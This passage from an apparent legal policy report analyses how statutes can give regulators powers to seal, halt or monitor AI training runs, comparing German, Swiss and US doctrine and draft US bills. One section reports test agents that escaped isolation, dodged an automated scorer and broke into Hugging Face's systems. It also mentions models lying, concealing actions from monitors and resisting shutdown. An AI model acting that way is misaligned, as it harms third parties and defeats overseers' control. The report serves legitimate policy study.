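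The Federal Constitutional Court limited the idea of dynamic protection in its 2021 ruling on the German climate act. It accepted that fixed rules can harm basic rights in fields where knowledge keeps changing, but held that this did not excuse parliament from legislating on climate, because the law there had to make new developments possible as well as keep up with them. A government could therefore use Kalkar to defend a flexible technical standard, but probably not a statute that left the basic decisions about AI to a ministry.

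In 1989 a court in the state of Hesse applied the demand for a parliamentary decision far more strictly. The chemical company Hoechst was building a test plant to make human insulin with genetically engineered organisms, and a group of citizens sued. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reports that the court ordered Hoechst to stop construction immediately. The court said such plants "may not be constructed and operated" until parliament specifically allowed gene technology, so authorities could not rely on the general pollution law under which they license industrial plants.

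The court reasoned from the state's duty to protect life and health. Critics answered that this reversed the constitution's logic, since a free country requires a justification for banning an activity, not for doing it. Later courts did not follow the ruling strictly. If they had, Northlab would have needed an act of parliament to start training, and the regulator would hardly have needed a power to halt it. Regulators should not count on a court to revive the ruling's reasoning for AI.

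The ruling showed that relying on an old general statute can harm everyone involved when a court finds that it does not fit a new technology. The federal government was already preparing legislation, and the judgment put parliament under pressure to finish it. The Genetic Engineering Act followed in June 1990, about seven months later. Hoechst's insulin plant did not start production until the late 1990s. An explicit statute passed in time would have protected the neighbours by setting safety conditions and given the company a licence it could rely on.

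### What American judges ask

Under American constitutional law, vagueness is a problem mainly in statutes that punish people. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on disruptive noise near schools, but explained why vague laws are dangerous. A vague law punishes people who could not have known they were breaking it. It also leaves police and juries to decide what is forbidden, which invites arbitrary enforcement, and it can deter people from lawful speech.

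LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans who share passwords or look at social media at work. Prosecutors brought charges for conduct such as breaking a website's terms of service, until courts interpreted the Act's key wording more narrowly. One appeal court warned that crimes so common and so seldom prosecuted "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

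A crime of "conducting dangerous AI research" would have the same problem, but a crime of breaking an official seal would avoid it because the seal itself is the warning. This is an advantage of making companies liable for disobeying specific orders, though officials could still choose arbitrarily whose machines to seal.

Delegation is a smaller obstacle. Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency work out the details if the statute provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court applied this lenient test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which telecommunications companies subsidise phone and internet services. Even a general clause on AI danger would probably pass if it stated its purpose and some limits.

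The harder test is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the country's electricity production from coal towards other sources. In another case that year, the Court held that a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not extend to a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. Both phrases worked much like general clauses, and the Court did not accept either as authority for such a large measure.

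Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that a licensing system for frontier models would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They argue that Congress would not have to spell out each policy, but that the statute would have to make clear that the agency may, for example, restrict the release of models. They are probably right about licensing. An order pausing every frontier training run in the country would plainly raise a major question too, but a government could plausibly argue that a seven-day seal on one laboratory is too small a measure to raise one.

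An emergency does not clearly loosen the requirement for clear statutory authority. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to defeat the tariffs, and the main dissent would have relaxed the requirement in foreign affairs. A government that defended an AI order on national security grounds might therefore win over some justices who would reject the same order as domestic regulation. If the statute clearly authorized the order, the government would not need to rely on that argument.

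Roberts also said that when Congress means to grant a tariff power, it uses words such as "duty", requires an investigation or a public hearing first, and sets limits. One statute caps the tariff at 15 per cent and 150 days. A drafter could write a halt power the same way, by naming the order, setting its maximum length, and stating what the regulator must do before issuing it.

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). As Mark and Scher explain, courts may still consider the agency's view but must exercise their own judgment. Even when an agency's authority is clear, a court can still block an order it finds badly reasoned, as a federal judge did with the 2010 drilling moratorium in the Hornbeck case.

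### One sealing power in three versions

The effect of these tests is easiest to see on a draft. Suppose that Northlab's country wants to let its regulator seal premises and machines. The shortest version is a general clause:

> The Authority may take any measure necessary to avert a serious danger to public safety from the development of an AI model.

An explicit version names the measure and limits it:

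> (1) The Authority may seal a room or machine if specific facts give it reasonable grounds to believe that work done there creates a danger of death or serious injury to many people, and that no milder order would avert the danger.
>
> (2) The seal must do no more than is necessary to stop that work, and must not interrupt a service on which life or health depends.
>
> (3) The seal lapses after seven days unless a court extends it.

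The third version keeps these paragraphs and adds a narrow residual clause, meaning a small general clause for cases that the list has missed:

> (4) If the danger is immediate and no other power in this Act can avert it, the Authority may take another temporary and reversible measure, no more severe than sealing, for at most 48 hours. It may not repeat the measure on the same facts. This paragraph does not authorise destruction, confiscation or a ban on publication.

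The general clause is better than the British search power in *Gillan* because it requires the measure to be necessary. But it sets no time limit, provides for no supervision and leaves the choice of measure entirely to the regulator. The European Court of Human Rights might accept it as the basis for a pause of a few hours, but probably not for sealing a data hall for several months. German judges would object that parliament had avoided a decision it should have made itself. Swiss judges would have a similar objection, because the clause, even in a federal act, is too vague for anyone to know what significant restriction to expect.

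In the United States, the general clause would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. Whether it authorised a seal would depend on the size of the operation, and sealing one machine would be legally safer than closing an industry. In any country, the officer outside Northlab's data hall would have to decide alone whether "any measure necessary" includes closing a room that also contains a hospital's systems.

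Paragraph 2 of the explicit version answers that officer's question by forbidding sealing the hall and directing the officer to Northlab's own racks. A company can foresee when an officer may seal its equipment, a court can check each condition, and the time limit restricts how long a mistake can last. This version should satisfy the European tests if the legislature also provides a proper appeal, and it gives the clear authorisation that American courts look for.

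A power to "seal a machine" might not stop the training run. The drafter pictured a laboratory where work stops when the staff go home, but Northlab's engineers control their chips over a network. The chips can keep calculating behind a sealed door until day 60. A court might read "seal a machine" to include switching it off, but it might also conclude, as in *Learning Resources*, that a legislature that named one measure did not mean to grant another.

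Paragraph 4 partly covers that mistake. Officials could disconnect Northlab's racks for 48 hours while they sought a longer order, but they would first have to show that the danger was immediate. It is doubtful that they could do so on day 39, with publication three weeks away. It would be better to amend paragraph 1 so that sealing a machine includes disconnecting it and shutting it down, and to keep the residual clause for problems that nobody has yet noticed.

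The US Supreme Court read a similar clause narrowly in *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021). A public health statute authorises measures such as inspection, fumigation, disinfection and the destruction of infected articles, along with "other measures" that officials judge necessary. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal agency used it to ban evictions across much of the country. The Court held that the agency had probably exceeded its power, because the listed measures indicated what kind of "other measures" Congress had in mind. By that reasoning, paragraph 4 would support cutting a network cable, which resembles sealing a machine, but not ordering every laboratory in the country to stop work.

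In Europe the residual clause would have a better chance than the general one. Like the German police acts, it lets officials use a general power to fill gaps but not to avoid the conditions on the listed powers. Its requirements of immediate danger and no alternative match the Swiss exception, but parliament would have enacted them in advance. Without the ban on repetition, officials could renew a 48-hour measure every two days and never use the explicit power, which has a court deadline.

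### Matching the wording to the severity of the measure

The German and Swiss rules suggest that the more severe a measure is, and the harder it is to undo, the more explicit its legal basis should be. In the American cases, courts reach a similar result by considering economic and political importance. Applying this principle to the ladder of measures gives roughly the following scheme.

| Measure | Suitable legal basis |
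|---|---|
| Asking for information that a company may refuse, publishing advice | The regulator's general mandate |
| Demanding documents, inspecting business premises | An explicit power in the statute, with technical details in regulations |
| Imposing safety conditions on a project | An explicit power with an open safety standard, as in Kalkar |
| Halting or disconnecting a project for hours or a few days | An explicit power, with a residual clause for immediate danger |
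| Long halts, restrictions on release, seizure, sealing | A separate explicit power for each, with its own trigger and time limit in the statute |
| Confiscating equipment, destroying weights | A separate explicit power for each, with the strictest conditions; no use of a residual clause |

A measure's severity also depends on its duration and scope, so the statute should account for both. It can do this in stages, for example by allowing a brief seal on reasonable grounds and requiring stronger evidence for each extension.

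A mistaken halt wastes computing time, which the state can pay for, but a mistaken deletion may destroy the only copy of something that took months to make. Inaction can also be irreversible, if the regulator lets Northlab publish its weights and the employee turns out to have been right. This favours giving the regulator wider discretion over measures that preserve the situation, such as a brief disconnection, because they keep both options open until someone has examined the evidence.

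A legislature can foresee that officials may someday have to erase a model, even if it cannot foresee why. It can therefore write an explicit destruction power with an open description of the danger and strict conditions on its use. This would answer the objection that the strangest emergencies, which a list of powers is most likely to miss, might demand the most severe response, such as immediately erasing a model that was copying itself to new machines. An explicit power would also serve officials better in a crisis than a general clause, because they would not have to wonder whether "any measure necessary" extends to destroying a company's most valuable property.

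### When a precise rule misses its purpose

The sealed room with its chips still running is an example of what *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls governance misspecification. A legislature often cannot state its purpose in a form that people can apply, so it uses a substitute, or proxy, that they can recognise more easily. The rule fails when the proxy no longer matches the purpose. LawAI borrows the idea from AI research, where OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, which scored more than finishing the race.

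Some badly specified rules cover too little. In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. The treaty's wording did not forbid this, and the two countries did not agree on a better ban until 1979.

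The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated digital recorders in great detail because Congress assumed that digital tape would become the main format for home recording. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player that copied music from computers, the court found that the Act did not apply, though it acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

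Other rules cover too much. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned technology designed to break the encryption on films and music. One of its architects said the drafters had meant to ban "black boxes", physical devices with almost no lawful use. Those devices never appeared, and courts applied the ban to software and even to links to software, which raised free-speech questions that Congress had not considered.

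An AI statute could cover too little or too much. A power to halt "training" may not apply to a developer who improves a finished model by a method that engineers call something else. A power over "data centres" may not cover a training run spread across hundreds of offices, yet may cover the hospital that shares Northlab's hall. Thresholds based on the amount of computing carry the same risk.

Proxies are still useful. LawAI cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison between a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and an instruction to drive safely. The limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but everyone can follow it and the police can enforce it consistently. A simple number suits routine duties, such as deciding which companies must file a report, since an unnecessary report does little harm. An emergency power should depend more directly on the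 danger, because a developer who has found a gap in a definition may be the one the regulator needs to stop.

LawAI recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing them often, and stating a rule's purpose in its text. For the sealing power, the statute could state that a seal serves to stop dangerous work, including work controlled remotely. A judge would then have good reason to read "seal a machine" as covering its network connection. A purpose clause could not add a power that the legislature had left out, but it would help where the wording allows two readings.

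A legislature can also keep the measures in the statute and let the regulator update the technical definitions by regulation. In the United States, such updates are slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment normally takes another 30 to 60, and a second review can take 90 more. If both reviews use their full time, the process takes roughly seven to eight months, plus months of drafting. A complex rule with 180 days of comment could need a year. Northlab could finish three consecutive training runs before the shorter process ended.

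Congress could shorten rulemaking by exempting the AI regulator from White House review or by setting a deadline that leaves no time for it. Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency. But a regulator that skips consultation loses the chance to hear from engineers that its new definition is wrong. A sensible compromise would let an urgent rule take effect at once but expire after a few months unless the regulator has completed the ordinary process by then.

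Regulations also have limits in Europe. Under the German Basic Law, a statute that delegates rule-making must state the content, purpose and extent of the power it grants. A regulator could therefore use a regulation to clarify that sealing a machine includes disconnecting it, but it would have to go back to parliament for a power to destroy models.

In Kalkar, the judges held that the legislature may have to re-examine its original decision if new and unforeseen developments call it into question. An AI statute could make this re-examination routine by requiring the regulator to report every use of its residual clause to parliament within a month. Each report would propose either adding the measure to the list of explicit powers, with its own conditions, or ruling it out in future.

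## Defining which AI work is covered and what triggers action

The sealing power drafted for Northlab's country covers any room or machine where dangerous work is done, whoever does it. Most AI bills are narrower. They define a scope (the developers, models or research that the law covers) and a trigger for action. If Northlab is outside the scope, the regulator cannot act, however strong the evidence. The regulator also has to wait for harm to happen if the law makes that the trigger.

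### What a scope can measure

The simplest technical measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it from the number of chips and the days they ran. But it is a rough guide to danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty built on compute limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They accept that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they point out that better algorithms and data keep raising what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute. A limit that permits only harmless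 models today will therefore permit more capable ones each year until somebody lowers it.

A limit set in dollars becomes outdated even faster than one set in operations. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, and each operation also achieves more. Dollar limits appeal mostly for political reasons, because legislators understand dollars and can easily see that the law exempts small firms.

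Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares firms that could not afford to comply. But revenue has very little to do with danger. A start-up with billions from investors but no product has no revenue, and neither does a laboratory that builds a model only for its own use.

Capability, such as the ability to help someone design a biological weapon, is much closer to what the legislature worries about. But regulators cannot use a test of the finished model to decide who needs permission to train it. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities.

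A scope defined by research topic can cover a discovery made on a handful of chips, which the other criteria would miss. But research topics are hard to separate. An engineer who halves the computing needed to train a translation model may have done the same for a frontier model, so a ban on efficiency research would also cover a great deal of ordinary engineering.

Legislators can also base a law's scope on data centres. *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, defines a covered data centre by its computing capacity. This approach applies to the company that owns the chips Northlab uses, but a developer can avoid it by spreading a run over many small sites.

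### The definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) combines several of these criteria. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would make large AI companies keep the ability to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

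| Term | Definition in the bill |
|---|---|
| Covered technology | An AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing |
| Covered entity | An entity that operates such technology, makes it available to third parties through an interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year |
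| Exemption | Entities that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use |
| Covered incident | Outside structured testing: a model sabotages a lawful shutdown; its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or a loss of control occurs |
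| Loss of control | Outside structured testing, a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend |

A company must meet all three conditions to be a covered entity, so the bill would leave out new developers for some time. If a company released its first large model in March 2027 and earned $500 million from it by December, the bill would cover the company only from January 2028, however dangerous the model was at release.

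The condition about third parties could exclude models whose weights are published for download. Northlab plans to release its model this way, which involves neither an interface nor a hosted service. If a court read "similar mechanism" as narrowly as the Supreme Court read "other measures" in the eviction case, a download would probably not count. The bill would then apply to models that a company can switch off, but not to those that nobody can recall after release. This may be deliberate, because no developer could obey an order to shut down copies on strangers' computers. But it leaves a serious gap in the weeks before publication, when Northlab still controls every copy.

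The academic exemption has little effect at present, since an organisation that earns $500 million from AI is hardly non-commercial, but it could matter later. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses, national security, and how developers make weights available. The Secretary could lower the revenue figure but could not remove the exemption, because Congress would have written it into the statute, so a university with a dangerous model would still not be covered. The best defence of the exemption is that very few universities can spend $100 million on computing.

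These annual updates are a good way to keep the bill's fixed figures from becoming outdated, but it is less certain that they could fix its other problems. Changing $100 million to $50 million is plainly an update, but extending the law to developers who offer nothing to anyone looks more like a new law, and a court might well treat it as one.

Much of the difficulty comes from using the same scope for a standing duty and an emergency power. Keeping a shutdown system ready costs money every day, so it makes sense to require it only of large companies. Because an emergency order costs a company nothing until an emergency occurs, a drafter could keep the revenue test for the standing duty but apply the emergency power to any developer whose model meets the trigger.

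### Northlab's run in dollars

Running Northlab's 4,000 chips for 60 days uses 5.76 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, but at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour the run costs $14.4 million, about a seventh of the bill's threshold. The bill would cover the run only if the price exceeded $17 per chip-hour.

The table shows how large a run would have to be at three assumed prices.

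| Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours that cost $100 million | Chips needed to use them in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 80 million | About 55,600 |
| $2.50 | 40 million | About 27,800 |
| $5.00 | 20 million | About 13,900 |

At the middle price, a developer with 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's range for a frontier model, could train for more than five months before crossing the threshold. The Secretary would determine the market price, and that choice matters a good deal because the same chip can cost much less on a long contract than by the hour.

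The bill also doesn't specify which computing counts. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and some of them fail. A company that spends $30 million on the final run and $80 million on experiments is covered only if "developed utilizing" includes the experiments as well as the final run. The same problem arises when a company starts from somebody else's published model, since others did the expensive part of the work. These questions would change the result for Northlab only if its experiments cost about six times as much as its final run.

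### An incident that began in a test

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. Perez describes how about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They set up a message board, escaped from the test environment to the internet and tried to dodge the automated scorer marking their work. Seven hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and blocked it without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

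Supporters of a shutdown law would expect it to cover this incident. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered entity. The definition of covered technology depends on development cost and does not mention release, so the models under test would not be excluded for being unreleased. Nobody reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage, but the agents' conduct fits the definition of loss of control because OpenAI had not set them the goal of breaking into another company. Evading the scorer might also count as concealment, if a scorer is a "monitoring mechanism".

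The obstacle is that the bill excludes red-teaming "or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. But if a controlled environment is what distinguishes red-teaming, other structured testing presumably does not need one. OpenAI could therefore reply that its evaluation was still running when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the exclusion covers all of it. A judge might find this absurd given the law's purpose, but it is a defensible reading of the text, and an official with an hour to decide should not have to worry about it.

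The bill's text bears the date 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so its drafters were probably thinking of tests that stay where they belong. For those the exclusion is sensible. Testers deliberately provoke models into lying and resisting shutdown, and a company that risked an emergency order every time it succeeded would soon test less. One more sentence would keep that protection and close the gap:

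> The testing exemption does not cover an event that affects a computer system or a person outside the test environment without the permission of those concerned.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the episode to the European Commission's AI Office as well as to the public. It contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

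Even with a better definition, an order would have come too late to stop the attack. For four days nobody could have identified which company to send it to, and by then Hugging Face had ended the attack. A late order could still have kept OpenAI from restarting the test before understanding what had happened.

### Suspicion, credible risk and harm

The law must specify how much a regulator needs to know before acting. Perez contrasts AI with an escalator, where the hazard is visible and anyone may press the stop button. Even then, people hesitate. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The danger from a frontier model may be visible only to specialists, who may disagree, so officials have even more reason to wait.

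Harm that has already occurred is the easiest trigger to prove, though investigators may still need weeks to add up the cost of a cyberattack and longer to show that a model caused it. It is also the least useful trigger for irreversible dangers. If Northlab publishes its model's weights and somebody uses them to kill ten people, the trigger will be met, but by then no order to Northlab can recall the model.

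The AI Kill Switch Act avoids part of this problem by counting some warning signs as incidents even if nobody is hurt, such as a model concealing its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But these definitions set no minimum severity. Scher and colleagues observe that current models tend to lie to users and exploit unintended solutions to their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Each such episode arguably involves a goal that nobody intended, so the Secretary could find a loss of control at nearly any large developer in nearly any week. Any order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary could still choose which of these developers to act against.

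The bill is also inconsistent about timing. It directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to have graduated controls, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its functions, for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Yet the Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so the government could not make a company use these controls on evidence of risk alone.

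Suspicion sits at the other extreme. The employee's report about Northlab is enough to make a sensible official want to look. But if suspicion justified a long halt, a rival could stop a competitor's run with a letter. If it justified nothing, the regulator would never obtain better evidence. Suspicion should therefore open an inquiry, including tests of the model, and a halt of any length should require a credible risk. The statute has to say what that means, for instance:

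> A credible risk exists where test results, documents or testimony that the Authority has examined show a realistic possibility of death or serious injury to many people. A lower likelihood is enough where the possible harm is graver.

The second sentence uses the sliding scale that the German judges approved in Kalkar. "Realistic possibility" can be read broadly or narrowly, as Northlab's lawyers would point out. But it requires the regulator to examine something, which a bare reference to danger does not, and it sets a lower threshold than the probable harm that German police law requires. On day 39 the regulator could not meet this standard with an untested report. It might meet it by day 45 if its own tests showed that one of the saved checkpoints gave workable help with a weapon.

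### Banning superintelligence and what might lead to it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would act much earlier through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which they introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

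*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence more broadly, as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Because the earlier definition included AI that only matches human performance, the ban could have applied to Astra.

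For AI below superintelligence, the bill would pause all work on "advanced" systems, which its summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter. They would also have to file plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

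Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that laboratories would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and that its secretary could adjust the threshold as technology advanced. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and individual employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. In an earlier summary, the sponsors also threatened companies with a "corporate death penalty".

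Northlab's run would be close to the compute limit in H.R. 10538. Suppose each of its chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work. Over 5.76 million chip-hours, the run then uses about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. At 49 per cent it would be just over. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same run exceeds the limit, so the statute would also need to specify how to count operations. On the same assumptions, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million corresponds to about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the H.R. 10538 limit.

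An adjustable threshold can be kept from becoming outdated, but it also gives one official enormous influence over an industry. A secretary could lower the threshold until it covered university projects, or raise it as a favour to a large company. A statute could reduce both risks by requiring the secretary to publish the evidence for each change. Critics of open-ended powers also worry about the length of the pause, which lasts until the department is fully staffed. Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

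The bill's most contentious part is its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of these traits, even if nobody outside the company used it.

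Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports the objection, because it describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The pause is temporary and the department exists to issue charters, but a permanent ban on traits that frontier models already have would leave it few frontier models to charter. The ban is therefore hard to defend by saying that the bill is meant to stop frontier development. The earlier summary gives the department the task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a solution. A grace period for removing them would make the ban consistent with the chartering system, if developers can remove them at all.

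The scope of a ban on AI systems that deceive humans depends heavily on its wording. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one. If that counts as deception, everyone who has downloaded an open model possesses a banned system. A narrower ban could cover systems that, without being instructed to, mislead their operators about what they are doing.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Combined with a phrase like "could lead to", this invites a constitutional challenge for vagueness. Supporters reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof that a system is superintelligent may come too late. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a Resistbot petition, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It is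 a good argument for letting a department classify systems and order developers to stop, but a weak one for imprisoning someone who guessed wrongly before the department had classified anything.

Northlab's run is below 10^25 operations, so it might escape the pause, but keeping the checkpoints would still break this law if the employee is right and the dangerous capability is on the list. The company could be in breach before it had finished investigating the employee's report, and its safest course might be to delete the evidence. A duty to report the capability and preserve the checkpoints under official control would work better than a ban on possession.

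Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the department work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would not depend on them. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up within about six months of an American pause. Casar tells those who prefer voluntary commitments that no other industry sets safety limits by its own tolerance for risk. He is broadly right, but the comparison does not address foreign competition. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

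*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. By November, with a Democratic majority about to take over, Wilkins said the bill was gaining momentum but doubted whether moderate Democrats would support it. Like the Kill Switch Act, it would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that H.R. 10538 uses this term once and never defines it.

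A narrower bill would have to define when AI "greatly" accelerates research, which is hard. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is unclear whether a doubling would meet the definition. The bill could set a numerical threshold, or it could cover research in which AI systems choose and carry out experiments without a person approving each one. An inspector could check the second criterion from a laboratory's records.

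### Controlled and prohibited research

MIRI's draft agreement regulates AI training runs according to how much computation they use. It would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by the authorities of a coalition led by the United States and China, and runs below 10^22 would need neither. On the assumptions used above, Northlab's run would have passed the lower threshold within two hours and the upper one on day 8, so it could not lawfully have continued to day 39.

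The limits are low because Scher and colleagues think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. The team estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

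The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit would inconvenience many universities and small firms with no interest in frontier AI, but it was chosen because a hidden group of 16 chips could not do much. At the rate assumed for Northlab's chips, 16 would take about five years to reach the prohibited level, while 16,000 would take less than two days.

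Chip limits alone would eventually fail, because researchers can make models more capable by improving the algorithms. The draft therefore also restricts research, allowing "controlled" research to continue under supervision and banning "prohibited" research. The restrictions target work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a method for training one large model on thousands of scattered home computers would hinder verification because inspectors could no longer find the chips.

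A research ban is far more intrusive than a compute limit. Inspectors can count chips, but an algorithm may be a page of mathematics in a notebook. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means, to detect forbidden work, and a researcher may not know in advance that an idea about efficiency will matter for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable and expect a continued race to be worse. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or doubts that a halt would reduce it, will judge the research ban differently but might still accept monitoring of large training runs.

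A national legislature could adopt the division between controlled and prohibited topics without adopting MIRI's thresholds. It could list a few controlled topics, require laboratories to register projects on them, and let the regulator attach conditions. It should describe prohibited experiments as concretely as it can, such as letting a model retrain its successor without human approval, because scientists need to know whether the work they are planning is banned. The regulator could add controlled topics by regulation as the field changes. Adding to the prohibited list should require an act of parliament, because banning research on a topic restricts scientific freedom more severely than any condition on how that research is done.

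## Monitoring AI projects: reports, inspections and testing

Under the definition of credible risk drafted for Northlab's country, the regulator may halt a run only on the basis of test results, documents or testimony it has examined, and so far it has examined none. Monitoring powers let it gather such evidence after an employee reports a concern. They range from a registration form to software that records what researchers do on their computers. A legislature can impose the mildest powers on every developer all the time, but the most intrusive require a reason specific to one company and usually a judge's approval.

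### Registration and incident reports

Through registration, a regulator learns that a project exists, who runs it, where the chips are and how much computing it will use. With a register, Northlab's regulator would have known about the run on day 1 instead of day 39. But a register does not show what a model can do, and it omits any developer who fails to register or falls outside the definition. The safeguards can be as light as a short form and secrecy about the hardware's location to guard against theft. The charters in H.R. 10538 would go further and make developers wait for permission.

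Incident reports cover failures that outsiders could not see. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, so Northlab's run, just below that figure, would not trigger the duty unless the Commission individually designated the model as having systemic risk.

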